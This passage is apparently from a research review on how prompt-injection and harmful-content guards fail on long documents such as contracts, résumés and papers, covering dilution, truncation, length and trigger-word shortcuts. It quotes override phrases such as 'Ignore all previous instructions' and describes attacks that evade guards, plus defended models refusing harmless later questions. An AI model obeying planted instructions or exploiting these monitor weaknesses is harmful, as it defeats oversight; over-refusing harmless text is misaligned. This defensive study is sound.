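where yⱼ is token j's activation vector after a small neural network has processed it, and q and v are learned vectors. Suppose exp(q·y) is 3,000 for one suspicious token and 1 for every other token. The suspicious token gets 75% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.3% in a prompt of 900,000. Keeping the 75% would take a value about 900 times as large, which requires adding only 6.8 to q·y. Training on short prompts gives the probe no reason to learn this.

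Training on long inputs works, as the last row of the table shows, but it cost 22 times as much. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the training hardware's memory, so the software had to keep moving data in and out.

Rolling attention came close to the same result using only short training data. Taking the highest rolling average comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, which used runs of 40 tokens. If neighboring scores were independent, averaging 10 tokens would reduce their standard deviation by a factor of √10. The expected maximum over 900,000 tokens would then be roughly 1.4 times a single token's standard deviation, compared with about 4.9 for the highest single token. Averaging mostly removes the effect of a stray high score but preserves the full effect of a harmful request that raises the scores of ten or more consecutive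 tokens.

The moving average smooths much less because half of its weight is on the latest token. It reduces random variation only as much as averaging three tokens would. This may partly explain its higher false-positive rate, although rolling attention also uses a more complex network.

Taking a local maximum works poorly when the evidence is spread across the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested probes for detecting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. On most datasets, probes that used the maximum or rolling maximum did worse than those that used averaging or attention. The paper suggests that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. In one set of medical texts, where a few specific words may have been enough, the two maximum-based probes did nearly as well as the others.

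Some of the differences between the Gemini probes are small. The published rates for long inputs match whole numbers of errors among 812 harmless prompts and about 231 attacks, so the miss rates of 1.73% and 3.03% correspond to 4 and 7 attacks. The rates for the probe trained on long inputs don't fit these totals, so its test set apparently differed somewhat. The content of the added code, as well as its length, may have contributed to the false alarms. These uncertainties are too small to explain the difference between 0.5% and 82% false positives.

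A language model that reads the whole prompt isn't always a safe alternative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an older model, flagged 0.7% of the long harmless prompts and missed 6.06% of the long attacks. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of those attacks.

### Maximum pooling and hallucinations

Research on hallucinations, false statements in a language model's answers, seems to support using maxima on long texts without reservation. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained a hallucination detector on a language model's activations. A small network turns each token's activation vector into 256 features. Max pooling then keeps the highest value of each feature across the answer, so the values can come from different tokens. A final layer combines the 256 values into one score.

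They compared this with averaging the same features, using LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. They ran the experiment with limits of 256 and 1,024 tokens per answer and measured AUC:

| Language model | Average answer, in tokens | AUC with mean pooling | AUC with max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 188 → 391 | 0.768 → 0.851 | 0.781 → 0.861 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 237 → 922 | 0.669 → 0.728 | 0.750 → 0.849 |
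| Llama-3.3-70B | 241 → 983 | 0.753 → 0.742 | 0.781 → 0.788 |

Max pooling had the highest AUC of all seven detectors in every setting. It also beat mean pooling on short answers averaging 6 to 35 tokens, in all twelve combinations of language model and dataset, so its advantage isn't limited to long texts.

Fujikawa and Sato attribute the result to dilution during training. If only s of an answer's T tokens carry information, averaging shrinks the signal from which the network learns by a factor on the order of T/s. Their proof assumes that every feature is exactly zero on uninformative tokens, which also rules out the false-alarm problem, since the maximum of any number of zeros is zero. Real features don't meet this assumption exactly, and how the network processes them before pooling also matters. When the researchers applied max pooling directly to the raw activations, it did worse than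 averaging in nine of the twelve short-answer comparisons.

The length comparison also has limits. The two settings used different prompts and produced different shares of false answers, and for the two larger models the long setting had only 69 and 35 hallucinated answers for training. With Llama-3.3-70B, the lead over a detector that averages the highest 10% of token scores was only 0.005. If scores are normally distributed, the expected value of that average levels off at about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean instead of continuing to grow with length. However, averaging would still dilute a signal confined to much less than 10% of the text.

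### Good ranking with a drifting threshold

Max pooling can rank long answers well and still raise too many false alarms at a fixed threshold, because AUC doesn't involve a threshold. Suppose harmless short texts score 0 on average and short attacks score 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-positive rate and misses 25% of attacks. Now suppose that greater length adds 3 points to every score:

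| | Short texts | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, harmless | 0 | 3 |
| Average score, attacks | 3 | 6 |
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| False-positive rate at 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| Miss rate at 2.33 | 25% | 0.01% |

The ranking among long texts is as good as before, but the threshold no longer works. The problem affects AUC only if the test set mixes lengths. A short attack and a long harmless text both average 3 points, so the attack scores higher only about half the time. The AUC for an equal mix of short and long texts is about 0.87.

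The 20-head MultiMax probe seems to have been in a similar position. When Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of their original weight, which favors higher thresholds, its false-positive rate on long prompts fell from 82.14% to 23.40%, while its miss rate on long attacks rose only from 0.0% to 0.87%. So it could tell most long attacks from harmless prompts, and its original threshold was simply too low for that length. On short attacks, however, the miss rate nearly doubled, from 9.51% to 18.33%. (They picked the best of 100 training runs under each weighting, so a change of run may explain part of the difference.)

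The hallucination detector's threshold won't necessarily drift in the same direction, because its final layer can give a feature a negative weight, so that a higher maximum lowers the score. Longer factual answers could therefore cause either more or fewer false alarms, and AUC can't show which. Fujikawa and Sato also trained their detector on answers produced under the same length limit as the test answers, whereas most of the Gemini probes were trained without long prompts.

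Even the ranking becomes less accurate if the texts are long enough. Suppose a single token reveals an attack, with a score 5 standard deviations above the average for harmless tokens. Among harmless texts of 1,000 independent tokens, only 0.03% contain a token that scores higher, so the AUC is close to 1. Among those of 900,000 tokens, 23% do, and the AUC falls to about 0.80, which changing the threshold cannot improve.

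## What detectors learn about length from their training data

How often a guard flags harmless windows depends partly on its training data. The guard can learn to use the length, position, format or vocabulary of the attacks in that data as shortcuts.

### A detector that takes length as an input

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) gave their detector each prompt's length as an input. They wanted to catch a then-new type of attack, a request followed by a long string of gibberish. GPT-2, an early language model, gave most of these prompts a perplexity above 1,000. Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, but many of those were very short, such as a single word or phrase from the middle of a conversation. The attacks were longer because each one added gibberish to a complete request.

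They therefore trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on two inputs, perplexity and the number of tokens. The data included 1,407 machine-generated attacks, 79 human-written ones and about 175,000 harmless prompts. Alon and Kamfonas report results as F2 scores, which give a miss four times the weight of a false alarm:

F2 = 5·TP / (5·TP + 4·FN + FP).

TP is the number of attacks caught, FN the number missed and FP the number of harmless prompts flagged. The test set had 359 machine-generated attacks, 23 human-written ones and about 26,000 harmless prompts. With those totals, the published scores imply approximate numbers of false alarms:

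| Rule | F2, machine-generated attacks only | Implied false alarms | False-positive rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 87.0% | about 270 | 1% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 91.6% | 20 to 90 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Perplexity and length | 99.1% | about 1 | under 0.01% |

The first two rows are based on the assumption that a plain threshold misses every human-written attack, which is plausible because the perplexity of those attacks resembled that of ordinary text. The two-input classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks but only 4 of the machine-generated ones.

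Length may have helped the trees in two ways. Short texts tend to have higher perplexity, so the trees could correct for this known bias by setting a higher perplexity threshold for them. The trees could also learn that attacks have a certain length. One program generated all the gibberish attacks from the same 20-mark starting string, so the test attacks probably had similar lengths to the training attacks. Success on the test attacks therefore doesn't show which of the two the trees learned.

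The classifier flagged prompts that were both surprising and about as long as the training attacks. It would probably miss attacks in much longer documents. For example, a request with 15 tokens averaging 4 nats of surprise, followed by 20 tokens of gibberish averaging 9 nats, has an overall perplexity of about 950. If the same gibberish came at the end of a 1,000-token document averaging 3 nats, the overall perplexity would be only 23.

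### When the classifier has to infer length

Most guards take only text as input, but a neural network can infer how long the text is. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts, which try to make a language model break its safety rules, averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as regular prompts. The jailbreak prompts also grew longer from month to month, so a classifier that fitted one month's lengths could misclassify prompts from the next.

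To see how strong this cue could be, suppose both groups have exponentially distributed lengths, with means of 555 and 370 tokens. Length alone would then separate them with an AUC of 0.60. By Bayes' rule, learning that a text has L tokens multiplies the odds that it is an attack by

p(L | attack) / p(L | harmless) = (370/555)·exp(L/1110).

The factor is 0.73 at 100 tokens and 1.6 at 1,000. It is about 220 at 6,434 tokens, the length of the median contract in CUAD. A classifier that learned this formula from chat prompts would treat almost any contract as an attack, even though being a contract is not evidence of a jailbreak.

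A guard with a 512-token limit can't make this error in full, because it processes the contract as a series of full windows, and the factor for a full window is only 1.06. Under these assumptions, a windowed guard that learned the length cue would be slightly less likely to flag short texts, and the cue would barely affect its scores for full windows.

### Harmless text in a late position

In many training sets, the planted instruction comes late in the prompt. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether this leads a defended language model to reject harmless text in the same position. They studied StruQ and SecAlign, two methods that retrain the language model itself to resist planted instructions instead of putting a guard in front of it. They joined two harmless questions from the same test into one prompt and measured how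 often the model refused each. On MMLU, the refusal rates for the first and second questions were:

| Language model | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% → 4.0% | 6.0% → 90.0% | 3.5% → 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% → 2.3% | 2.4% → 62.2% | 1.1% → 89.6% |

Accuracy also fell. Llama 3 with StruQ answered 60.0% of first questions correctly but only 5.0% of second questions. In another test with five questions per prompt, Mistral with StruQ responded less often the later a question came.

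Total length can't explain the difference, since both questions were in the same prompt. But some of these refusals may be what the defense is designed to produce. StruQ trains a model to prioritize one instruction field over everything in the data field, and a second question resembles the extra instructions the model has learned to disregard.

A guard that learned the same cue would flag long documents more often if it processed them whole, because more of their text would be at late positions. Splitting the document into windows would limit the effect, since positions restart in each window.

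*The Illusion of Role Separation* found that models fine-tuned to distinguish a developer's instructions from a user's text relied partly on a similar cue, how close the text was to the beginning. Changing the position IDs, the numbers that encode each token's place in the sequence, reduced the models' reliance on such cues. This alters position without changing the words or the number of tokens.

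### Trigger words

A guard can also learn to flag individual words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, looked for words such as "ignore" that are much more common in attacks than in ordinary requests. They compared each word's frequency rank in the two groups, then had a language model and three people with security expertise remove irrelevant words. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining words, and checked them by hand.

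Meta's Prompt Guard 1 flagged 99.1% of these sentences, but it also flagged 73.2% of ordinary harmless texts, so trigger words explain only part of its false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 43.4% of these sentences and 13.8% of the ordinary texts.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the trigger words from the 113 sentences that contained three of them. The table gives false-positive rates per text:

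| Guard | Ordinary harmless texts | Sentences with trigger words | Same sentences without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

They conclude that removing the trigger words sharply reduces refusals. That is true of ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, but the other three guards still flagged most of the same sentences, or nearly as many different ones. Lakera Guard's flagging rate was 49 points higher on the trigger sentences than on ordinary texts, yet removing the trigger words lowered it by only 11 points. Most of the gap must come from other differences between the two sets.

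The Lakera figures also conflict with Li and Liu's earlier test, in which the guard flagged 42 of all 339 sentences (12.4%). In the later test, it flagged 66 of the 113 sentences with three trigger words. The guard, its settings or the sentences must have differed between the two tests.

Trigger words can produce length bias even if a guard has learned nothing about length, because longer documents contain more of them. Suppose trigger words occur once per thousand words of harmless text, and each occurrence has a 10% chance of pushing its window over the threshold. If the occurrences are independent, the false-positive rate for a document of w thousand words is

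1 − exp(−0.1·w).

This is 2% for a 200-word email, 10% for 1,000 words, 39% for 5,000 and 86% for 20,000. The calculation applies to guards that flag a document if any window exceeds the threshold. If a guard instead averaged its evidence over the whole text, its score would depend on the density of trigger words. A 200-word email with one "ignore" has five per thousand words, so it would look more suspicious than a 5,000-word report with five such words, which has one per thousand.

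A sentence with more trigger words isn't necessarily more likely to be flagged. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 38% of sentences with one or two trigger words and 54% of those with three, but FMOPS and Deepset each flagged about 98% of sentences with one or two and 87% or 88% of those with three. These figures assume that both tests used the same sentences and versions of the guards.

### Retraining with harmless uses of the words

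Li and Liu also trained their own guard, InjecGuard, and corrected its bias toward trigger words. They tested a first version on every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was a sign of bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts using random combinations of the flagged tokens, and retrained the guard from scratch with these texts added to its training data.

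The false-positive rate on the 339 trigger sentences fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the miss rate on attacks fell from 24.1% to 22.6%. Continuing to train the old guard on the new texts lowered the false-positive rate only to 31.9%. Checking single tokens may overlook words that the guard flags only in a longer context.

Li and Liu had earlier made the problem worse by adding 435 attack examples in 17 formats that were rare in their data, such as emails and CSV files. These made up only 0.6% of the training set, but the false-positive rate on the trigger sentences rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. The additions included no harmless examples in the same formats for the guard to learn from.

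### What audits of training data found

Liu checked the training data of two guards for material from the benchmarks that developers use to compare them. One was PIGuard, which gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every text he tried. Its training data includes 1,116 texts from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code. These texts have a median length of 715 characters.

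With thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate per text, PIGuard missed 4.9% of BIPIA's test attacks but 97.9% of attacks in tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. None of the BIPIA test attacks were in PIGuard's training data word for word, but they came from the same source as that data and appeared in the same kinds of text.

A second comparison tests whether training on an attack's wording helps PIGuard detect it in different surrounding text. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions from the InjecAgent collection, all in short prompts with a median length of 178 characters. Liu planted all 62 in the output of shopping tools. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with instructions from its training data and 55.8% of those with the other nine. Nine instructions is a small sample, but the results show no sign that training on the wording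 helped detection.

In contrast, Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks and the training data of Horizon-Labs, the other guard in the audit. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. It had the highest detection rates on both agent benchmarks, at 82.2% and 100.0%, and flagged less than 1% of harmless tool outputs on each. Liu concludes that the form of the training texts matters more than whether the guard has seen the attack wording. That form includes length, layout and context, and the audit doesn't separate their effects.

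His experiments with format come closer to doing so. Tool outputs in AgentDojo are in YAML, which puts a field name before each value. Removing the field names lowered PIGuard's per-output false-positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7% and barely changed its detection rate. Since this also shortened the text, length could have contributed. Another guard, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of the text. Changing the label from "other" to "tool result" lowered Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4% on one benchmark. The text stayed the same, so neither its length nor its vocabulary explains the change.

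*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studied activation probes trained on 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. A separate classifier identified which dataset a text came from with a score of 96.6%. If a dataset contains only attacks, recognizing the dataset is enough to label its texts correctly, and length may be one of the features that identify it.

The AUC was 8.0 to 16.5 points lower, depending on the language model, when the researchers tested on a dataset left entirely out of training than when training and test texts came from the same datasets.

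Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested what such probes rely on by rewriting harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For example, a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten requests. After Wang and colleagues rephrased the instruction in two sets of these requests, the rate fell to between 0% and 17%.

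The first step doesn't rule out that the probe relied on length, because such a probe would also have flagged the harmless rewrites, which were as long as the attacks. The paraphrases suggest that it relied on phrasing, but only if their lengths also stayed close to the originals.

### Length-sensitive features inside a detector

A sparse autoencoder can help show what a classifier responds to. It is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, between 28% and 44% of the most important features for detecting attacks depended on which datasets were in the training data. This shows that the probes used shortcuts, but it doesn't show how many of those shortcuts involved length.

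In *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues used activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to detect machine-written text. They found two features that were very sensitive to sentence length. Feature 8689 helped detect text from GPT-3.5 and later models, and feature 14919 helped detect text from the older Bloom family. But in general, the features that responded most to superficial properties overlapped little with those that mattered most to the classifier.

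Sentence length is different from document length, since a long report can consist of short sentences. But document length also affects the results directly, because Kuznetsov and colleagues add up each feature's values over all the tokens in a text. These totals grow with length even if a feature is equally common in long and short texts.

In one of their comparisons, a classifier using summed autoencoder features outperformed one using averaged activations. They suggest that the autoencoder helped by separating features that the original activations mix together. But the sum also preserves information about length that the average largely removes. Comparing summed features with averaged features would show how much of the improvement came from length.

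### Separating length from position and vocabulary

Controlled changes to a harmless text can show which of the three cues a detector relies on. For each cue, the table shows which change should affect the score of a detector that relies on that cue alone.

| Change to the text | Length cue | Position cue | Vocabulary cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral text at the end | Score changes | No change | No change |
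| Move a passage later without changing the total length | No change | Score changes | No change |
| Replace trigger words with neutral words of the same length | No change | No change | Score changes |

If the detector averages over the text, the first test should also control for the density of trigger words, because neutral additions lower it. The added text should then have the same density as the original. The lengthened text should also fit within the detector's input limit, since any text the software cuts off can't affect the score.

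Li and colleagues came close to the second test with their paired questions, but they compared different positions in one prompt instead of moving a passage through otherwise fixed text. To test the effect of vocabulary, they inserted either a trigger word or a random technical term of similar length into harmless prompts. They report that only the trigger words increased refusals, which rules out the slight added length as the cause.

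None of these experiments carries out the first test. Heimann and colleagues lengthen contract passages, but each longer passage also contains new words. Their method can therefore show that a guard's false-positive rate changes with length, but not whether the guard responds to length itself or to the added words.

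## False alarms on long legitimate documents

Contracts are a hard test for prompt-injection guards because they are long and full of instructions to the people who sign them. Heimann and colleagues at the contract-review company Ivo AI report that nobody had previously published false-positive rates for such guards on contracts. They tested eleven guards on 683 private contracts from the company's review service and on the 510 public contracts in CUAD. The private set is mainly software subscriptions and service agreements, with some order forms and amendments.

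Nine guards scored windows of 512 tokens. Horizon Labs and Wolf Defender scored windows of 2,048 tokens, as their vendors recommend. A guard flagged a contract if any window scored above 0.5.

| Guard | Private contracts flagged | CUAD contracts flagged | Implied rate per window, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | 18% |
| Deepset | 91.36% | 100% | 17% |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 11% |
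| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 7% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | 1.5% |
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 4% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 1.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.08% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.05% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |

The last column gives the rate per window, calculated from the document rate. The calculation assumes that the windows are independent and that every contract has the median length of 13 windows, or about 4 of the longer ones.

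For comparison, a plain search for five patterns, such as "disregard previous instructions", flagged two private contracts and no CUAD contracts. No guard beat this search at both avoiding false alarms and detecting attacks.

### How much of the rate is due to length

The implied rates per window are probably too low, because windows of the same contract tend to get similar scores. If all of a contract's windows got the same verdict, the rate per window would equal the rate per document. For contracts of median length, TestSavant's rate per window is therefore between 11% and 79%. Having many windows accounts for 67 of the 79 percentage points in its rate per document at the low end of that range, and for none at the high end.

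Contract lengths also vary widely around the median. A tenth of the private contracts have fewer than 245 tokens, a tenth have more than 11,392, and the longest fills 358 windows. If each window independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the longest contract would have a 97% chance of being flagged, compared with 1% for a one-window contract.

Heimann and colleagues tested guards on passages of increasing length, all short enough to fit in one window. Deepset and DistilBERT flagged nearly everything once a passage reached 16 to 24 tokens, which is shorter than a typical sentence. Their true rate per window on such text is therefore close to 100%, and the 17% and 18% in the table are far too low. The number of windows can hardly matter for these two guards, since one ordinary window is enough to trigger a flag. They passed only 59 and 52 private contracts, and 83 contracts in that set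 fit in one window, so perhaps they passed only very short ones.

Prompt Guard 1 had the opposite bias and was much more likely to flag a 64-token fragment than a 96-token passage. Very short contracts produce such fragments, but long ones don't because the software evens out the last two windows when the final one would be less than half full. The private set has more very short contracts than CUAD, which may partly explain why Prompt Guard 1 flagged 17.42% of the private set but only 6.08% of CUAD.

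TestSavant flagged passages at about the same rate at every length, so longer windows don't explain its false alarms, though a larger number of windows might. Most of the other guards almost never flagged the passages. ProtectAI v2 appears to be one of them, yet it flagged 60.61% of the private contracts. A false-alarm rate of about 7% per window would be enough to produce that figure. The false alarms could also come from title pages or signature blocks, which the test left out because it used only text from the middle of contracts.

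Legal phrasing may also contribute. In a separate experiment, Heimann and colleagues put "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof" in front of test sentences. This raised ProtectAI v2's average score by 0.463 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as "Ignore all previous instructions" did (0.464). The legal phrase raised most other guards' scores much less. Contract clauses often open with this phrase, so a long contract is more likely to contain it. However, the test sentences also contained instructions to a reader, so the phrase may have less effect in an ordinary clause.

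The two collections have almost the same median length, but CUAD has more very long contracts. Its contracts average 21.0 windows, compared with 14.7 in the private set, and only 3.3% fit in one window, compared with 12.2%. If the number of windows were the main cause of false alarms, every guard should flag a larger share of CUAD. Four did, but six flagged a smaller share, and the small version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged nothing in either set. For the six guards that flagged a smaller share, differences in the text must have outweighed the difference in length.

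Scanning errors such as "Govern ment" are unlikely to be an important cause of false alarms. They appeared in at least 90% of the contracts that Heimann and colleagues sampled from each collection, but explained only about 3% of the variation in scores.

The researchers inserted the same 14 passages into 60 contracts from each collection, and the choice of contract accounted for up to 97% of the variation in a guard's scores. They take this to suggest that flag rates vary systematically with length and structure, and warn that people with longer contracts may get worse service. However, the contracts also differ in vocabulary and subject, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. The small version of Prompt Guard 2's scores also depended mostly on the contract, but it raised no false alarms.

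Length therefore explains very little of the per-document flag rate for Deepset and DistilBERT. It could explain much of the rate for TestSavant and ProtectAI v2, by turning a moderate rate per window into a high rate per contract. For Prompt Guard 1, very short texts are a more likely cause than long ones. Grouping the contracts by number of windows would give a firmer answer, but Heimann and colleagues report only overall rates.

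### Sending the alarms to a stronger model

A cascade can reduce false alarms by having a small model screen every window and a stronger one check only the windows that the first flags. If the first model flags 1% of harmless windows and the second clears 95% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.05% per window. If windows are independent, the rate for a 100-window document falls from 63% to 4.9%, though it still grows with length. The cascade can't catch an attack that the first model misses.

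Heimann and colleagues used a cascade of two general language models from Anthropic, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the first stage and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 as the second. Haiku alone flagged 1.67% of the private contracts and 5.00% of those in CUAD, while Opus flagged none. On private contracts, the cascade also raised no false alarms and caught 90.0% of the planted instructions that guards are meant to detect, as many as Haiku alone. It cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone. Using Opus for every contract would have cost 6.5 times as much as the cascade.

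The second stage was most useful for harmless text addressed to machines. Heimann and colleagues inserted a sentence asking any AI reviewer to include the contract's effective date in its summary. Haiku flagged 80.0% of the contracts with this sentence, and the cascade flagged none.

The false-positive rates of zero are uncertain because the language models probably scored only 60 contracts from each collection. Haiku's rates of 1.67% and 5.00% correspond to 1 and 3 contracts out of 60, and no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510 gives those percentages. With an actual false-positive rate of nearly 5% per document, a model could still produce no false alarms among 60 contracts. Heimann and colleagues also tried keeping only the flags in which Haiku expressed 95% confidence. They report a false-positive rate of 0.53% for this version, which can't be a share of 60 contracts and may be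 a rate per window.

Augey, Levy and Akdemir (2026), in *RAPIDS*, describe a similar cascade for résumés at the job site Indeed. They tested it on 168 real résumés with planted instructions and 1,777 harmless ones. The first stage was a small guard model that they trained further on résumé attacks, with a threshold low enough to catch nearly all of these attacks. It flagged 3.52% of the harmless résumés, or about 63. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then checked the flagged résumés.

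The published precision and recall imply that the full cascade raised 3 false alarms, or 0.17% of résumés. GPT-5-mini raised 7 when it checked every résumé. The cascade can raise fewer false alarms than its stronger model alone because it flags a harmless text only when both models misclassify it. It caught 165 of the 168 attacks, one fewer than GPT-5-mini alone, at about 3.5% of the cost.

### Papers, résumés, emails and code

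Augey and colleagues also tested guards without further training, and false alarms depended heavily on the type of document. ProtectAI v2's precision and recall imply about 4 false alarms among the 1,777 harmless résumés, a rate of 0.23%. The same guard flagged 60.61% of the private contracts. If length were the only difference, an average contract would have to offer as many chances for a false alarm as about 410 independent résumés. Even if the guard scored only the first half of each résumé, length could explain only a small part of this gap, and legal language is a more likely cause.

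For TestSavant, by contrast, length could explain the difference between résumés and contracts, assuming that the two studies used comparable versions of the guard. Its large model flagged about 402 of the harmless résumés, or 23%. A document with six times as many independent chances of being flagged would be flagged 79% of the time, which is close to the rate on contracts.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on scientific papers, résumés, email threads and code reviews of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents of each type, and the researchers also collected real documents, including rejected conference papers and emails from the energy company Enron. They made the attacked versions by adding a passage that claimed to come from someone in authority, such as a conference organizer, so the miss rates apply only to this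 kind of attack.

The table shows the lowest and highest rates per document across the four types.

| Detector | False positives, synthetic | Misses, synthetic | False positives, real | Misses, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 0–21% | 17–53% | 0–50% |
| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 0–14% | 63–100% | 0–7% |
| DeBERTa (ProtectAI) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0–3% |
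| Embedding-based detector | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Known-answer detection | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13–85% | 0% | 18–74% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0–4% | 37–98% | 0–2% | 33–100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 0–5% | 46–100% | 0% |

Four of the nine detectors each gave nearly every document the same verdict, so they couldn't distinguish attacks from harmless text at these settings. PIShield, which uses signals from inside a language model, was the best at avoiding false alarms while still catching some attacks, but it missed 85% of attacks in synthetic emails. Each synthetic rate comes from 100 documents and has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

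Liu and colleagues also split the documents into segments and flagged a document if any segment looked suspicious. With most detectors, smaller segments reduced misses but raised more false alarms, and no segment size gave a good balance. The increase in false alarms is expected, because a document with more segments has more chances to be wrongly flagged. A document of 8,192 tokens has 16 segments of 512 tokens or 64 segments of 128. If each segment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at either size, switching to the smaller segments would raise the document's false-positive rate from 15% to 47%.

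### Conflicting results for Prompt Guard 2

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged at most 1.02% of the contracts in either collection, but between 41% and 95% of LongPIBench's synthetic documents, depending on the document type. Prompt Guard 1 flagged more of the contracts (6% to 17%) than of the LongPIBench documents (no more than 4%).

Model size probably isn't the reason. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they used the 86-million-parameter or the 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, but both had very low false-positive rates on contracts.

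They also don't say whether the software cut off long inputs, but the guard must have processed the added passage, because the passage clearly affected the verdict. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 75% of the clean synthetic papers and 100% of the attacked ones, and 41% of the clean résumés and 100% of the attacked ones. If the software had kept only the first 512 tokens, the guard would have received the same text for the clean and attacked versions of most documents, since the attack's success rates suggest that they normally placed the passage at the end.

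The guard may also give unreliable scores when it processes a whole long document at once. Heimann and colleagues used window sizes that suited the guards, while Liu and colleagues apparently gave the detectors each document in one piece in their main test. If this caused the false alarms, splitting the documents should have reduced them, but it increased them for most detectors. Prompt Guard 2 may have been an exception.

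Differences between genres could explain the conflict if the guard did score the LongPIBench documents in windows. In the test by Li and colleagues, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 7.4% of ordinary harmless texts. At that rate per window, a document with about 7 independent windows would have a 41% chance of a false alarm, and one with about 39 would have a 95% chance. Such documents would be roughly 3,600 to 20,000 tokens long, which fits the lengths in LongPIBench. The guard's implied rate on contract windows is below 0.1%, so contracts would have to be unusually easy for it.

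Genre doesn't easily explain why the ranking of the two Prompt Guard versions reversed between the two studies, though. Prompt Guard 1 raised far more false alarms than its successor in tests on short texts, as it did on contracts. The reversal could occur because the studies convert the models' outputs into verdicts differently. The available results rule out model size and simple truncation as full explanations, but they don't show how much of the conflict is due to genre, long inputs or a difference in the software. Running both versions on contracts and LongPIBench documents with the same code would separate these explanations.

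### Attacks that guards miss in long documents

A guard can also miss an attack because the document is long. Truncation is the simplest cause. The first 512 tokens make up 8% of a median-length CUAD contract. If a planted instruction is equally likely to be anywhere in the contract, a guard that scores only those tokens can't detect about 92% of attacks. It also has just one chance to raise a false alarm, so it may look very accurate on harmless documents.

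Splitting the document avoids truncation but not dilution within a window. In Heimann and colleagues' test, PIGuard flagged all four typical prompt attacks when they were alone, but only 54% of the contracts that contained them. Horizon Labs also flagged all four alone, and it flagged 99% of the contracts even though its windows were four times as long. The amount of dilution evidently depends on the guard as well as on the window size. (These percentages cover only contracts that the guard had passed before the attack.)

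Heimann and colleagues also wrote five attacks in the style of contract clauses. Four guards, including Prompt Guard 2 and Wolf Defender, flagged none of them even without surrounding text, so dilution didn't cause these misses and shorter windows wouldn't help.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tried to separate the effect of dilution from that of length itself. They studied 15 guards that look for harmful content, such as requests for help with violence, rather than for planted instructions. They placed short unsafe texts in harmless Wikipedia text and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The average miss rate rose from 24% to 75%, while the average false-positive rate changed by only about one percentage point.

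The control filled the same length with copies of the unsafe text, so no harmless text diluted it. The miss rate then rose only from 15% to 33%. This suggests that roughly 18 points of the 51-point increase in the first test might have occurred without dilution, leaving about 33 points due to it. The split is approximate because repeating a text also gives a guard more opportunities to recognize it.

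The guards' attention patterns also point to dilution. In six of the models, the share of attention on the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3 to 5 as the harmless text grew. Attention shares must add up to 1, the same constraint that weakened the Gemini attention probes on long prompts. When Chen and colleagues hid everything but the unsafe text from the models, detection in long documents rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they showed an equal amount of harmless filler instead, the guards still flagged 24.0% of the documents, so some apparent detections may not depend on the unsafe text.

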